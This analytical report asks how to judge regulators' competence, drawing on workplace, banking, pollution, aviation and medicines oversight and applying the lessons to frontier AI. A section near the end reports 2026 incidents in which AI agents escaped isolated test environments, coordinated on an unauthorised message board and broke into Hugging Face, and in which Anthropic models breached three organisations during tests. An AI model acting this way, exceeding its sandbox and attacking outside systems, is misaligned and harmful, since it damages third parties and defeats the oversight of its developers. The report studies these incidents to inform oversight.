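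Together, these studies make it likely that an OSHA inspection prevents injuries, but estimates of the reduction range from 4% to 20%, and it's unclear how long the benefit lasts. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, The Regulatory Review). The case for more inspectors looks good at that level of coverage.

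OSHA could also have done much more with the inspectors it had. Johnson and colleagues estimated that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to predict where a visit would prevent the most injuries, which is not always where the record is worst. Sending inspectors to the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The estimate comes from past data, and OSHA has not tried this targeting in the field. If the estimate is right, better targeting would have done as much as doubling the number of inspectors.

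OSHA had improved its targeting once before. Until 1999 it targeted whole industries with high injury rates, so its inspectors often arrived at fairly safe workplaces. According to Li and Singleton, OSHA began collecting injury figures from individual employers in 1996 and started using them in 1999 to choose which sites to inspect.

### Extra hours for large banks

Bank supervision is closer to the oversight of AI developers, because supervisors deal repeatedly with a small number of large, complicated firms. The US central bank divides the country into 12 districts, and each district's supervisors give extra attention to its largest banks. A bank that ranks third in its own district might rank tenth in another, so two banks of the same size can get different amounts of attention depending on where they have their headquarters.

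Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used records of supervisors' working time to compare the five largest banks in a district with similar banks outside the top five. In a 2016 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, they reported that supervisors spent 15 to 50% more hours on the top five. Those banks had less risky loans and more stable results, and their performance fell less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

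This is the best evidence here that more hours from a regulator can help, but the hours were not randomly assigned. The largest bank in a district may differ from a similar bank elsewhere in ways the researchers could not observe. For example, local prominence might affect how cautious its managers are. Supervisors may also assign their best people to the most important bank in the district, in which case some of the benefit comes from skill rather than time. All these supervisors also worked in an established system with access to the banks' books, and the same extra hours from people who could not assess a loan portfolio would presumably have helped much less.

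### Who does the work, and under what management

Officials doing the same job can perform very differently. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied 16 million purchases by public bodies in Russia and compared the prices that different buyers paid for narrowly defined items. They attribute 39% of the variance in prices for the same item to the individual officials and organisations that managed the purchases, though this doesn't mean that Russia could save 39% of its budget. The officials and organisations that paid low prices also did better on the quality of their spending, so they were not just buying worse goods.

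Rules can also work differently depending on who applies them. Best and colleagues found that favouring domestic suppliers when public bodies compare bids substantially improved purchasing, but only where the officials in charge were ineffective. A government that copies a rule from another country may therefore get a different result, even with the same number of officials. In frontier AI, a weak regulator may gain more than a strong one from having detailed rules rather than broad principles, but a study of a single purchasing policy can't settle that question.

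Buyers are fairly easy to rank by the prices they pay. Regulators' work is harder to measure, so we can't assume that skill explains 39% of the differences there too. But even in purchasing, a routine job with a measurable result, the number of officials leaves out much of what determines performance.

Management is the other part. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) studied 4,700 projects in Nigeria's civil service, which Rasul and Rogger describe in *Managing bureaucrats* as mostly construction projects such as roads and buildings. The study used independent engineering assessments to measure how much of each project was finished, and surveyed the organisations responsible about their management. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects. A working-paper version of the study, which covered 63 organisations,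 put the difference at 18% for each standard deviation of autonomy (roughly the gap between an average organisation and one that gives more autonomy than five-sixths of the others). Organisations that made more use of incentives and monitoring had lower completion rates.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A minister may leave a department alone because it already performs well, and may start monitoring one that keeps missing its deadlines. Still, the result fits the evidence from Gujarat, where officials who chose their own targets did better than a lottery. In both cases, people close to the work probably knew things that a fixed procedure would have left out. Autonomy helps less when those people know very little or are bribed to ignore problems.

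### Can a regulator buy expertise?

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists could rely on outside auditors. Gujarat did this for pollution, but the arrangement failed because each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher.

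The researchers tested a different arrangement in 233 of the 473 plants in a two-year trial, according to the research funder 3ie. A randomly assigned auditor visited each of these plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

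False reports of compliance fell by 80% compared with the old system, according to 3ie, and plants under the new system also polluted less. Auditors evidently could produce much better reports once they had enough money and a reason to report accurately. Under the old system, a survey of their qualifications could have looked good even though their reports were nearly useless. We can't tell from the trial which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. Random assignment alone might have done little if the fee had been too low to pay for measurements.

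The evidence on the auditors' bonuses seems to conflict with the finding from Nigeria that incentives were associated with worse results. One possible reason is that someone else could check an auditor's reading by repeating it, while much of a civil servant's work has no single correct answer. Evaluating a frontier model involves both kinds of task. A second team can rerun a test for dangerous capabilities, but a judgement that a safety case has left out an important danger is much harder to check or reward.

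Repeating the tests also takes skilled people. To recheck a developer's test, an official must know how to draw out the model's abilities and have access to the same version of the model. A regulator with ten good testers could perhaps recheck one in ten of the outside auditors' tests, but a regulator with none would have to trust the auditors or hire more outsiders to check them. Hiring outside experts can therefore reduce the number of specialists a regulator needs on its own staff, but it still needs some.

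### When added staff help

More staff help most when a regulator can already find and correct problems but has more cases than it can handle. OSHA was in roughly this position between August 2010 and September 2011, when its inspectors reached only 16% of the workplaces on its priority lists, partly for lack of resources. Extra inspectors could have visited more of the high-risk workplaces it had already identified. Extra staff add much less if a regulator can already examine every case thoroughly or doesn't know what to look for.

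Take the imaginary AI regulator that can thoroughly assess 19 of the 40 models released in a year. Suppose four of the 40 have a serious hidden fault, and testers find such a fault half the time when they assess a faulty model. The expected number of faults found is then:

faults found = faulty models × share of them assessed × chance of finding the fault

| Change | Share of faulty models assessed | Chance of finding the fault | Faults found in a year |
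|---|---|---|---|
| None, with models chosen at random | 47.5% | 50% | 0.95 |
| Twice as many staff | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Better choice of models | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Better testers | 47.5% | 90% | 1.7 |
| Better choice and better testers | 75% | 90% | 2.7 |

These inputs are invented, and different ones would change the ranking. Doubling the staff helps a lot in this example because the regulator starts with a long backlog and chooses models blindly. But choosing and testing models better finds more faults without adding staff. If officials already assessed all four faulty models, extra staff would help only by allowing more time to test each one.

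The terms are also multiplied together, so one very low value makes the result low. The old audit system in Gujarat covered its plants, but the regulator learned little from it because the auditors hid what was wrong. If the imaginary regulator's testers reported only half the faults they found, every figure in the last column would halve. Some hiring does raise more than one term, for example when new staff are better testers than the existing ones.

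### From factories to a handful of AI developers

Choosing which firms to inspect was a large part of the problem in Gujarat and for OSHA. This choice matters less for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers and a regulator can watch them all. Its staff still have to choose which models, dangers and claims to examine, and when. They probably have even poorer information for this than Gujarat's officials had. A pollution inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but no equally settled measurement exists for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

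A regulator can learn from a developer's past conduct. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) studies environmental enforcement in Texas, where inspectors who find a violation at one plant can step up enforcement at other plants with the same owner. Likewise, an AI regulator that found a developer had concealed a test result for one model could look harder at all of that developer's models. This would be easier with five developers than with thousands of factories, but with so few developers, the regulator would learn less about what careful ones normally do.

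Safety inspectors often know how to fix the hazards they find, for example by adding a guard to a machine, but nobody may know how to fix a dangerous model without making it much less useful, and the developer may dispute that it is dangerous. So even if testers find more faults, safety may improve less than the American results suggest. There are also likely to be few outside auditors who could help. If only three firms can test a frontier model, assigning them at random won't stop them from wanting other work from the same developers, though paying them a fixed fee from a common fund would still remove the most direct pressure.

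The banking study is the closest match to frontier AI in the number and size of the firms. For a team of six officials assigned to one developer, 15 to 50% more hours would take about one to three extra people, so a modest increase could be worthwhile. Hirtle and colleagues could measure the benefit, though, because banks have accepted indicators of risk. They used these because bank failures are too rare to study this way. AI disasters may be rarer still, and there is less agreement on how to tell whether one is becoming more likely.

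An AI regulator is also unlikely ever to get comparable evidence about its own work. The OSHA lottery covered more than 13,000 workplaces and still left room for doubt about a 3% effect. A lottery among six developers could detect only an enormous difference, and few governments would leave three of them unexamined. All these studies also estimate average effects, which barely change if an inspector misses one dangerous workplace among hundreds of firms. But a regulator of frontier AI might judge nearly every model well and still fail badly if the one it misjudged caused a catastrophe.

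## Can a regulator be judged by its results?

Countries set up regulators to prevent harm, so the most direct way to judge one is by how much harm occurs. But the amount of harm also depends on firms, criminals, customers and luck, and scholars disagree about whether an assessor can account for these influences. Frontier AI regulators are even harder to judge this way, because the technology's worst possible harms should be rare and some of its lesser ones may go unnoticed.

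### The case for outcome measures

In *Improving Regulatory Performance through Ex Post Evaluation*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese (2012) argued that evaluators of a regulation should measure the problem it was meant to solve, and wherever possible the ultimate problem. For a rule that requires developers to protect their models from theft, the ultimate problem would be the damage done with stolen models, and counting the developers with a written security policy would be a poor substitute for measuring it.

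Coglianese generally prefers to measure a rule's net benefits, the monetary value of all its good effects minus that of all its bad ones. If nobody can put a price on the benefits, an evaluator can measure cost-effectiveness, the cost of each unit of benefit. If that isn't feasible either, the evaluator can measure the impact alone, such as a change in health or security.

Whether rules are judged by impact or by net benefit can change which one ranks higher. Suppose one testing rule prevents two serious incidents a year and costs developers €30 million, while a stricter rule prevents three and costs €110 million. The stricter rule has the larger impact, but if each incident would have done €40 million of damage, its net benefit is only €10 million a year, compared with €50 million for the lenient rule.

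Nobody can observe incidents that did not happen, so these sums depend on a good estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Coglianese wants evaluators to imitate a laboratory experiment as closely as possible. A randomised trial is best, followed by a statistical comparison that isolates the effect of the rule, and then a comparison of carefully matched cases. The British government's guidance *Quality in policy impact evaluation* also places random allocation among the strongest designs for showing what a policy caused.

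Such studies are often more practical than officials assume. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, in *How do you know if a regulation worked* (2026), points out that statisticians, tax authorities and regulators already collect much of the necessary data, and that government analysts know the methods. The Federal Reserve (2025) recommends designing rules with later evaluation in mind. For frontier AI, a government could make developers report incidents for a year before a new safety duty begins, so that evaluators have a baseline.

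In 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that fewer than a quarter of its members systematically assess whether regulations achieve their objectives, according to the British Food Standards Agency. Such assessments are hard to do. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* reports on a project that examined 34 outcomes of 24 regulations, and describes credibly estimating what would have happened without the rule as the most demanding part.

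Coglianese's method, however, evaluates rules rather than regulators. If a parliament writes a useless duty and its regulator enforces it very well, an evaluator using the method will correctly find that the duty did no good, but that isn't evidence against the regulator.

The political scientist Robert Rotberg applies the outcome approach to whole governments. In *Good Governance Means Performance and Results*, Rotberg (2014) argued that governance ought to mean the services people actually receive. He objected to rating countries on impressions of their officials' impartiality or autonomy, and named Fukuyama among those who do so. The Conversation's *Measuring ‘governance’ to improve lives* sets out his method, which scores governments on 57 items in five groups: safety, the rule of law, political rights, economic opportunity, and health and education. The items include homicides, for safety,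 and life expectancy, for health. He leaves out budgets because they are inputs, and expert opinion because the result depends on which experts the researcher picks.

Anyone can check a homicide figure, and a low score shows a government which of its services most needs attention. Rotberg considers this diagnosis more important than ranking countries. But one of his examples is whether Singapore, which he calls wealthy and stable, is governed better than Indonesia. Wealth lengthens lives in many ways that have nothing to do with a health ministry, so a gap in life expectancy can show that Singaporeans live better without showing that their officials are more able. That distinction may not matter to a donor deciding where people need help, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a particular office is competent.

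### Fukuyama's objections

Fukuyama rejects outcomes as a measure of the quality of government, mainly because they have so many causes. He cites the Coleman Report, a 1960s study of American schools, which found that pupils' results depended much more on family and friends than on what the public sector put into schools. He also borrows the political scientist Joel Migdal's argument that two states with equal power to regulate can get different results because one society is better organised to resist. Two equally able AI regulators could also get different outcomes if one faced developers that published their test results and the other faced developers that fought every order in court.

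This objection is decisive against raw figures but weaker against a careful estimate of the regulator's own effect, such as the estimate for workplace injuries that came from the American inspection lotteries. Fukuyama accepts that statistical methods can control for outside causes but thinks they add further complexity and problems. These problems are serious when there are so few frontier developers to compare, so Fukuyama's main argument is much stronger for AI than for factory safety.

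He also argues that governments mostly produce services, which are hard to measure. For example, how long a case waits for trial has no bearing on whether the verdict is just. Likewise, the number of days an AI regulator spends on a safety case doesn't show whether it reached the right decision. But speed is a measure of how an office works, so this example counts against process measures at least as much as against outcome measures. Some of the harms regulators try to prevent are easier to measure than justice. An assessor could roughly estimate how much money criminals stole with the help of a frontier model. A gradual loss of human control over important decisions would be far harder to measure.

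Fukuyama's remaining objection is that good results can come from bad methods. A police state may suppress street crime by arresting and torturing suspects on a large scale. An AI regulator could similarly reduce incidents to zero by refusing every new model. Coglianese's measure of net benefits would reveal this problem, because it subtracts the value of the refused models. It would be less useful if the regulator had got its results by ignoring developers' right of appeal, since that loss has no obvious monetary value. An assessor who uses outcomes therefore also has to check that the regulator stayed within the law.

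Rotberg and Fukuyama disagree partly because they define governance differently. Rotberg defines it as what governments deliver, so outcomes measure it by definition. Fukuyama defines it as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, and would rather treat outcomes as something to explain using that ability. This report's definition of competence follows Fukuyama on this point.

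Even on Fukuyama's view, measures of ability must eventually be checked against outcomes, across many regulators and probably in several industries. If researchers scored regulators on skill and autonomy for thirty years and high scorers never prevented more harm than low scorers, the scores would be worthless. Outcome data can be good enough for this check even if they are too noisy to grade one regulator in one year.

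### Does a regulator have to prove that it caused the result?

Coglianese quoted Sparrow's view that agencies should not feel obliged to prove causality. Sparrow's work on policing suggests one reason to agree. In *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, Sparrow (2015) criticised police forces for defining success narrowly, through reported crime, arrests, cases cleared and response times. He argued that real success would mean spotting new problems early and suppressing them before they did much harm. If officials suppress a problem early enough, it never appears in the crime figures, so there is no fall in crime to explain.

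The same is true of a tester who finds a dangerous fault a week before a model's release. If the developer repairs it, the fault never causes any harm. A government that insisted on statistical proof would also push its regulator towards frequent harms spread over many similar firms, where proof is easiest, and away from rare catastrophes, which are the main reason for overseeing frontier AI.

Dropping the demand altogether would also be a problem, because a regulator could then take credit for every quiet year. A finance minister deciding whether to double its budget is entitled to ask what the extra money would achieve. But holding agencies to account for results has uncertain effects. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* discusses reforms that gave public bodies more freedom over staff and money in exchange for tighter accountability for results. Many of these reforms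 changed how officials behaved, but it is unclear whether they improved services or development.

Between these two positions, it seems reasonable to ask an AI regulator to show its effect on the conduct of developers, but usually not its effect on the national total of harm. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes an OECD scheme for evaluating how governments make rules, which collects data on inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes. Data on every stage don't establish causation, but they make modest conclusions easier to defend. If a regulator's records show that its testers reported a fault, the developer disputed it, the regulator ordered a repair and the fault was gone when the testers tried again, that is good evidence that the regulator caused the repair, even though nobody can calculate how much harm the repair averted. A regulator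 that oversees few firms could document every important case in this way.

### How little a quiet record proves

Sparrow (2020), in *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*, describes the public's attitude to rare catastrophes as almost binary. After a disaster, people assume the regulator was not paying attention. After a long time without one, they forget why the protections exist and start complaining about red tape. Simple arithmetic shows that both reactions usually go well beyond the evidence.

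Suppose that disasters happen independently of one another at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of having none in *T* years is then:

chance of no disaster = e^(−*rT*)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The table below compares a weak regulator, under which a disaster happens once every ten years on average (*r* = 0.1), with a better one that has halved the rate (*r* = 0.05). The last column shows how much a record with no disasters should change the view of an assessor who began by thinking the two rates equally likely.

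| Years without a disaster | Chance under the weak regulator | Chance under the better regulator | Odds that the regulator is the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 86% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 37% | 61% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 30 | 5% | 22% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 5% | 20 to 1 |

The weak regulator has a 74% chance of getting through its first three years without a disaster, so a clean record over that period is nearly worthless as evidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 disasters a year at the usual 95% confidence takes about 30 quiet years, because a regulator with that rate has a 5% chance of going that long without a disaster. Even that would only show that the rate is probably below 0.1. An assessor would need about 60 quiet years to conclude at odds of 20 to 1 that the rate is 0.05 rather than 0.1. The better regulator has only a 5% chance of going 60 years without a disaster, so even an assessor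 who could wait that long would probably not get this answer.

A disaster is also weaker evidence than it feels. In any year it is twice as likely under the weak regulator as under the better one, so a single disaster only doubles the odds that the regulator is the weak one. About 14 quiet years would cancel it out. An inquiry into the disaster can be far more informative about competence than the fact that it happened. Investigators might find, for example, that officials had the warning on file and never read it, which a count of disasters could not show.

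*Evaluating the Performance and Accountability of Regulators* (Scott, 2013) notes that many of the countries hit by the global financial crisis of 2007–2009 had recently made significant reforms to the structures, powers and rules of financial regulation. The reformed systems could neither anticipate nor prevent the crisis. An assessor who had judged them by the calm years just before it would have had little reason for concern.

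The formula also assumes a constant rate of disasters, which is implausible for frontier AI. Models improve within months, and years without a disaster from weak models are poor evidence about strong ones. Combining records from ten countries would give 30 years of experience in three, which would help if their risks were independent. But the leading developers offer the same models in many countries, so one faulty model could cause a disaster in all ten at once. The combined records would therefore be closer to three years of evidence than 30.

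### Incidents that nobody finds

Smaller incidents are more common, so an assessor could in principle judge a regulator sooner by counting them. Suppose an industry under a weak regulator averages ten a year. The chance of recording five or fewer in one year would be 7%, and the chance of recording ten or fewer in two years would be about 1%. An assessor could therefore recognise a halving of the rate within about two years, provided somebody finds the incidents.

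recorded incidents = incidents that happened × share of them that somebody finds

Imagine that country A has 50 incidents in a year and its oversight body finds 10 of them, while country B has 25 and its body finds 20. Country B has half as many incidents and its body finds 80% of them, compared with 20% in A, but a league table of recorded incidents would make B look twice as bad. If A's body also found 80%, its recorded total would rise from 10 to 40 with no change in actual incidents, and newspapers would probably report that AI had become four times as dangerous.

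One way to estimate the missing incidents is to compare two independent searches. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a team of outside researchers in country B finds 10 incidents, of which the oversight body had already found 8. The body seems to find about 80% of incidents, so its 20 imply a total of 25:

estimated total = (found by the body × found by the researchers) ÷ found by both

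In country A, the researchers might also find 10 incidents, of which the body already knew only 2. The estimate is then 10 × 10 ÷ 2, or 50. Both searches tend to find the conspicuous cases, which can make the estimate too low. If the overlap in country A were 5, the estimate would be only 20, less than half the true number. Incidents that a company has hidden from everyone would not affect the estimate.

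Counts of harm can also mislead because harm may come to light years after the failure that allowed it. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, gives the example of payment protection insurance in its guide *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016). Banks sold this insurance to many customers who did not need it or could not use it, and the full scale of the problem became clear only over time. Complaints were a poor guide to how much mis-selling was still going on, because customers might be complaining about sales from years earlier. The same delay could follow a theft of model files if the thieves waited before using them. The harm would then count against the regulator in that later year, when it might have done nothing wrong.

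### Intermediate outcomes

The National Audit Office rejects outcomes as the sole measure because outcomes alone would give little idea of whether the regulator was making any difference. It also found that regulators often went to the opposite extreme and reported mostly on their own activities. Intermediate outcomes, such as firms' compliance, lie between the regulator's activities and the final harm, and an assessor can observe them much more often than the harm itself.

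Environmental enforcement agencies have long measured their results. In *Outcome Performance Measures of Environmental Compliance Assurance*, Eugene Mazur, an OECD analyst, examined how ten countries used such measures. He assessed whether six types, including compliance rates, better environmental management by firms and reductions in risk, were measurable, analytically sound and relevant to policy. He found no best practice and no set of indicators that would suit every country. A measure's usefulness depended on its purpose, such as internal management or public accountability, and on whether officials could analyse it alongside their resources and activities.

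Compliance rates show why that last condition matters. Suppose developers have 200 safeguards and 160 of them work, a true compliance rate of 80%. A regulator that checks 20 at random will find that about 16 work. The next year, its staff get better at spotting likely failures, check the 20 most doubtful safeguards and find that only 8 work. The published rate falls from 80% to 40%, although the developers have changed nothing and the regulator has improved. An assessor who also knew how officials had chosen their targets would not take the fall as a sign that either had got worse.

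The regulator could avoid the problem by setting aside some random checks purely for measurement and using the rest to hunt for faults. But if 16 of 20 random checks found compliance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%, so a small change from year to year would not show that compliance had changed. Even perfect compliance prevents very little harm if the rule requires a safeguard that any determined user can evade.

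Near misses, events that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't, give an assessor more data than disasters do. For frontier AI, one might be an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that gets out of a closed test environment but touches nothing outside it. Near misses can reveal a weakness in time to correct it. But a rising count may mean that developers have become more careless, or that they have become more willing to report, which would be a success for the regulator. The share of near misses that a developer reported before anyone else found them is easier to interpret, although it leaves out those that nobody found. Near misses help predict disasters only if the two have similar causes, and even a hundred minor escapes by less capable agents may not show what a much more capable one would do.

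The time that firms take to repair faults is probably the most promising of these measures, because delay leaves people exposed to a known danger. According to the National Audit Office, Britain's Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services, planned to track something similar, namely the percentage of providers that failed a fundamental standard and how long they went on failing it. Suppose a developer repairs nine faults in ten days each and leaves another open for 200 days. The average for completed repairs is ten days, but it leaves out the fault that matters most. An assessor should therefore also report the share of faults still open after a fixed time, weighted by how dangerous they are.

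None of these measures removes the problem of attribution, because a developer may repair a fault after a customer complains or because an engineer is embarrassed. After inspections, Britain's Health and Safety Executive asks a sample of organisations what they did as a result. Firms may exaggerate to please an inspector who will return the next year, but their answers at least connect a particular action by the regulator with a particular change. An AI regulator could go further and keep dated records of which repairs a developer had planned before the regulator asked for them.

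In 2010 the National Audit Office worked with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to rate how much influence Ofcom had over each measure of its performance. A measure scored 1 if Ofcom influenced it more than outside factors did, 2 if the influence was equal and 3 if outside factors mattered more. For an AI regulator, the repair of a fault it had reported might score 1, the general compliance rate 2 and national losses from cyberattacks 3. These ratings are judgements, but publishing them would stop a minister from treating all three measures as equally good evidence about the regulator.

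Concentrating on measures that score 1 is also risky, because a regulator has most influence over its own paperwork. Britain's Pensions Regulator aimed for pension trustees to pass 13,000 of its online training modules in 2014–15, and they passed 17,385. The regulator recorded this as a success, but a trustee can pass a module and still run a pension scheme badly. Its report the following year listed indicators of its own performance separately from indicators of outcomes, such as the share of pensioners who depended on a compensation fund, so readers could tell the two apart.

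### The AI incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 show both the uses and the limits of such measures for judging oversight. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that these tests went back to April.

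| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Date from which any public authority could have known | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July | Five days from the start of the attack |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | Tests from April onwards | Anthropic, the developer | 30 July | Up to three or four months |

The dates in the fourth column are the latest possible, because a company may tell an authority privately before it tells the public, but both disclosures still came from companies. An authority that relied on public announcements would have known only what a victim had noticed or a developer had chosen to reveal. It could also have known about the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI had established its own role. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company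 found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents had probably carried it out.

These intervals mostly measure how quickly companies notice a problem and how open they are about it. To judge an authority, an assessor would also need to know when someone told it about the problem, what it did with that information and whether it had the power to inspect the tests beforehand. An authority without access to a developer's internal tests could hardly have discovered these breaches itself, so missing them would not show incompetence.

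Counting the incidents would be even less informative. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. A count by date of disclosure would rise that month, regardless of when the incident happened. Both companies' incidents also arose from testing, so a developer that never tested its models for hacking ability would have avoided them and might look safer. A regulator could reduce the number of such incidents by discouraging the tests, but everyone would then know less about what the models can do.

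Intermediate outcomes suit these cases better. A regulator could check at random whether developers' test environments really are closed, and treat an unauthorised message board among isolated agents as a near miss even if no break-in follows. It could also record how long a developer takes to discover that an agent has escaped. The nine days at OpenAI would be one starting figure. If, after the regulator began its checks, the interval at several developers fell to a few hours, the dated records might show whether the checks contributed.

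## Can a regulator be judged by how it works?

When disasters are rare, it takes decades to learn much about a regulator from outcomes, so several fields have outsiders examine how the regulator works. They read the regulator's laws and procedures, ask how it trains its staff and sometimes go along on an inspection. Nuclear power, aviation, medicines and money laundering control each have an international system of this kind.

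### Four systems and their marks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for nuclear safety, organises peer reviews of national regulators when their governments ask. The regulator first assesses itself against those standards. Senior regulators from other countries then check the self-assessment by reading documents, interviewing officials and observing an inspection. They write recommendations, milder suggestions and a list of good practices, but give no score. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and warns against comparing the number of findings between countries.

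The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, does give a score. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains how its audit teams use a standard list of questions, 790 of them between 2022 and 2024, on everything from aviation law to accident investigation. The state has to show evidence for each answer. If it can't, the auditors mark the question "not satisfactory", and the mark stays until ICAO has verified a correction. The score is then:

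effective implementation (%) = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Every question counts equally, so a state to which all 790 apply loses only 0.13 points for failing one, however important. ICAO partly makes up for this with two narrower scores. One covers the questions most relevant to operational safety, and the other covers what the authority does (licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems) rather than what it has on paper.

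The World Health Organization (WHO) places medicines regulators on one of four maturity levels. A regulator first rates itself on functions such as licensing, inspection, laboratory testing and clinical trial oversight, and a team led by WHO then checks the ratings. The weakest function sets the overall level, so a regulator with excellent laboratories and hardly any inspections stays near the bottom. WHO doesn't accept even a high level as sufficient proof of good work, so it also evaluates how a regulator performs in practice before listing it as one whose decisions other countries can rely on.

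The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, assesses whole countries. Experts from other countries grade a country's laws against 40 recommendations, and separately grade effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors get banks to manage their risks. Many countries get good grades for their laws and poor ones for using them. The effectiveness grades don't measure final outcomes, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Assessors rely instead on evidence such as investigations, convictions and confiscated assets, and on their own judgement.

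How assessors combine the answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose they ask 100 questions about the imaginary AI Authority, which has strong powers but nobody who can test a model. The questions are split equally among legal powers, organisation, procedures, testing and enforcement, and the Authority fails only the 20 on testing.

| Method | System that uses it | Likely result for the Authority |
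|---|---|---|
| Share of questions passed | ICAO | 80% |
| Weakest function sets the level | WHO | Lowest level |
| Separate grades for law and effectiveness | FATF | High for law, low for effectiveness |
| Written findings without a score | IAEA | A recommendation to acquire testers |

An aviation regulator that scored 80% would be well above the world average, but WHO's method suits frontier AI better because it effectively sets a minimum score for each step. Its drawback is that a regulator could improve greatly in four areas and stay at the same level because of the fifth.

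### Do the scores predict safety?

ICAO has the best data for answering this. The average score of 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO groups its questions into eight "critical elements". Five concern what a state has in place: aviation law, detailed regulations, an organisation, qualified staff and technical guidance. Scores for these rose by an average of 9.6 points. The other three concern what the authority does, and their scores rose by an average of only 3.7 points. The lowest score, 57.1%, was for resolving safety problems, up just two points in ten years.

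Writing a regulation may be quicker than learning to enforce it. But a state can also raise its score by copying another country's regulations, and ICAO found that 35% of the states that had adopted or adapted rules from elsewhere had no full process for keeping them up to date. This is hard to see in the score because ICAO's *Effective implementation (EI)* defines it as both a measure of a state's oversight capability and an indication of how far the state complies with ICAO's provisions.

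The scores are also unstable. ICAO could compare a state's latest audit with its previous one in 89 cases. The score rose in 50 of them, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes the overall gain of 4.9 points as a sign that its audits improve oversight, but in 47 of the 89 cases the score moved up or down by 15 points or more. A small authority that loses its only airworthiness engineers might get that much worse in a few years. Some of the movement, though, probably comes from revised questions or from auditors who judge similar evidence differently. Until somebody separates these causes, a ten-point gap between two countries is weak evidence that one has the better regulator.

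Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an ICAO document as saying that the scores were "shown to correlate with accident rates", but doesn't explain how ICAO showed this. Rich countries tend to have newer aircraft, better airports and better-funded regulators, so a correlation would appear even if the regulators contributed nothing. A convincing study would compare countries of similar wealth and traffic, or check whether accidents fell after a state's score rose.

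ICAO also compares the actual number of fatal accidents with a projection. It takes the lowest accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999 and applies it to the traffic of later years. The actual numbers after the audits began in 1999 are well below the projection, and ICAO partly credits the audits, along with better technology and other measures. That is reasonable, but the comparison can't show how much the audits contributed. There were also few unaudited states left to serve as a control group, because by the end of 2010 ICAO had audited 93% of its member states, whose airlines accounted for 99% of the world's air traffic.

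There is even less evidence about the other three systems. The IAEA gives no scores to compare with accidents, and as of October 2026 no known study had tested whether WHO's levels predict harm from bad medicines. For money laundering, the final outcome itself is unknown.

### The American audit and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it false readings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. When the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audited the United States in 2007, it scored the country at around 90%.

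That audit was ten years old when the FAA certified the aircraft. In 2009, two years after the audit, Boeing came under a scheme that let its own employees do much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, so the auditors could hardly have assessed how well the FAA would supervise it. An old score is even less useful for judging a frontier AI regulator, because the models it oversees may change completely between audits.

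A newer audit might not have caught the problem either. ICAO requires states to supervise people who do oversight work for them, and auditors can check that the authority has a documented process for this. But an international panel of aviation authorities concluded after the crashes that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software. An auditor could have discovered the FAA's lack of knowledge in advance only by asking its engineers to explain a specific safety-critical system on a specific aircraft.

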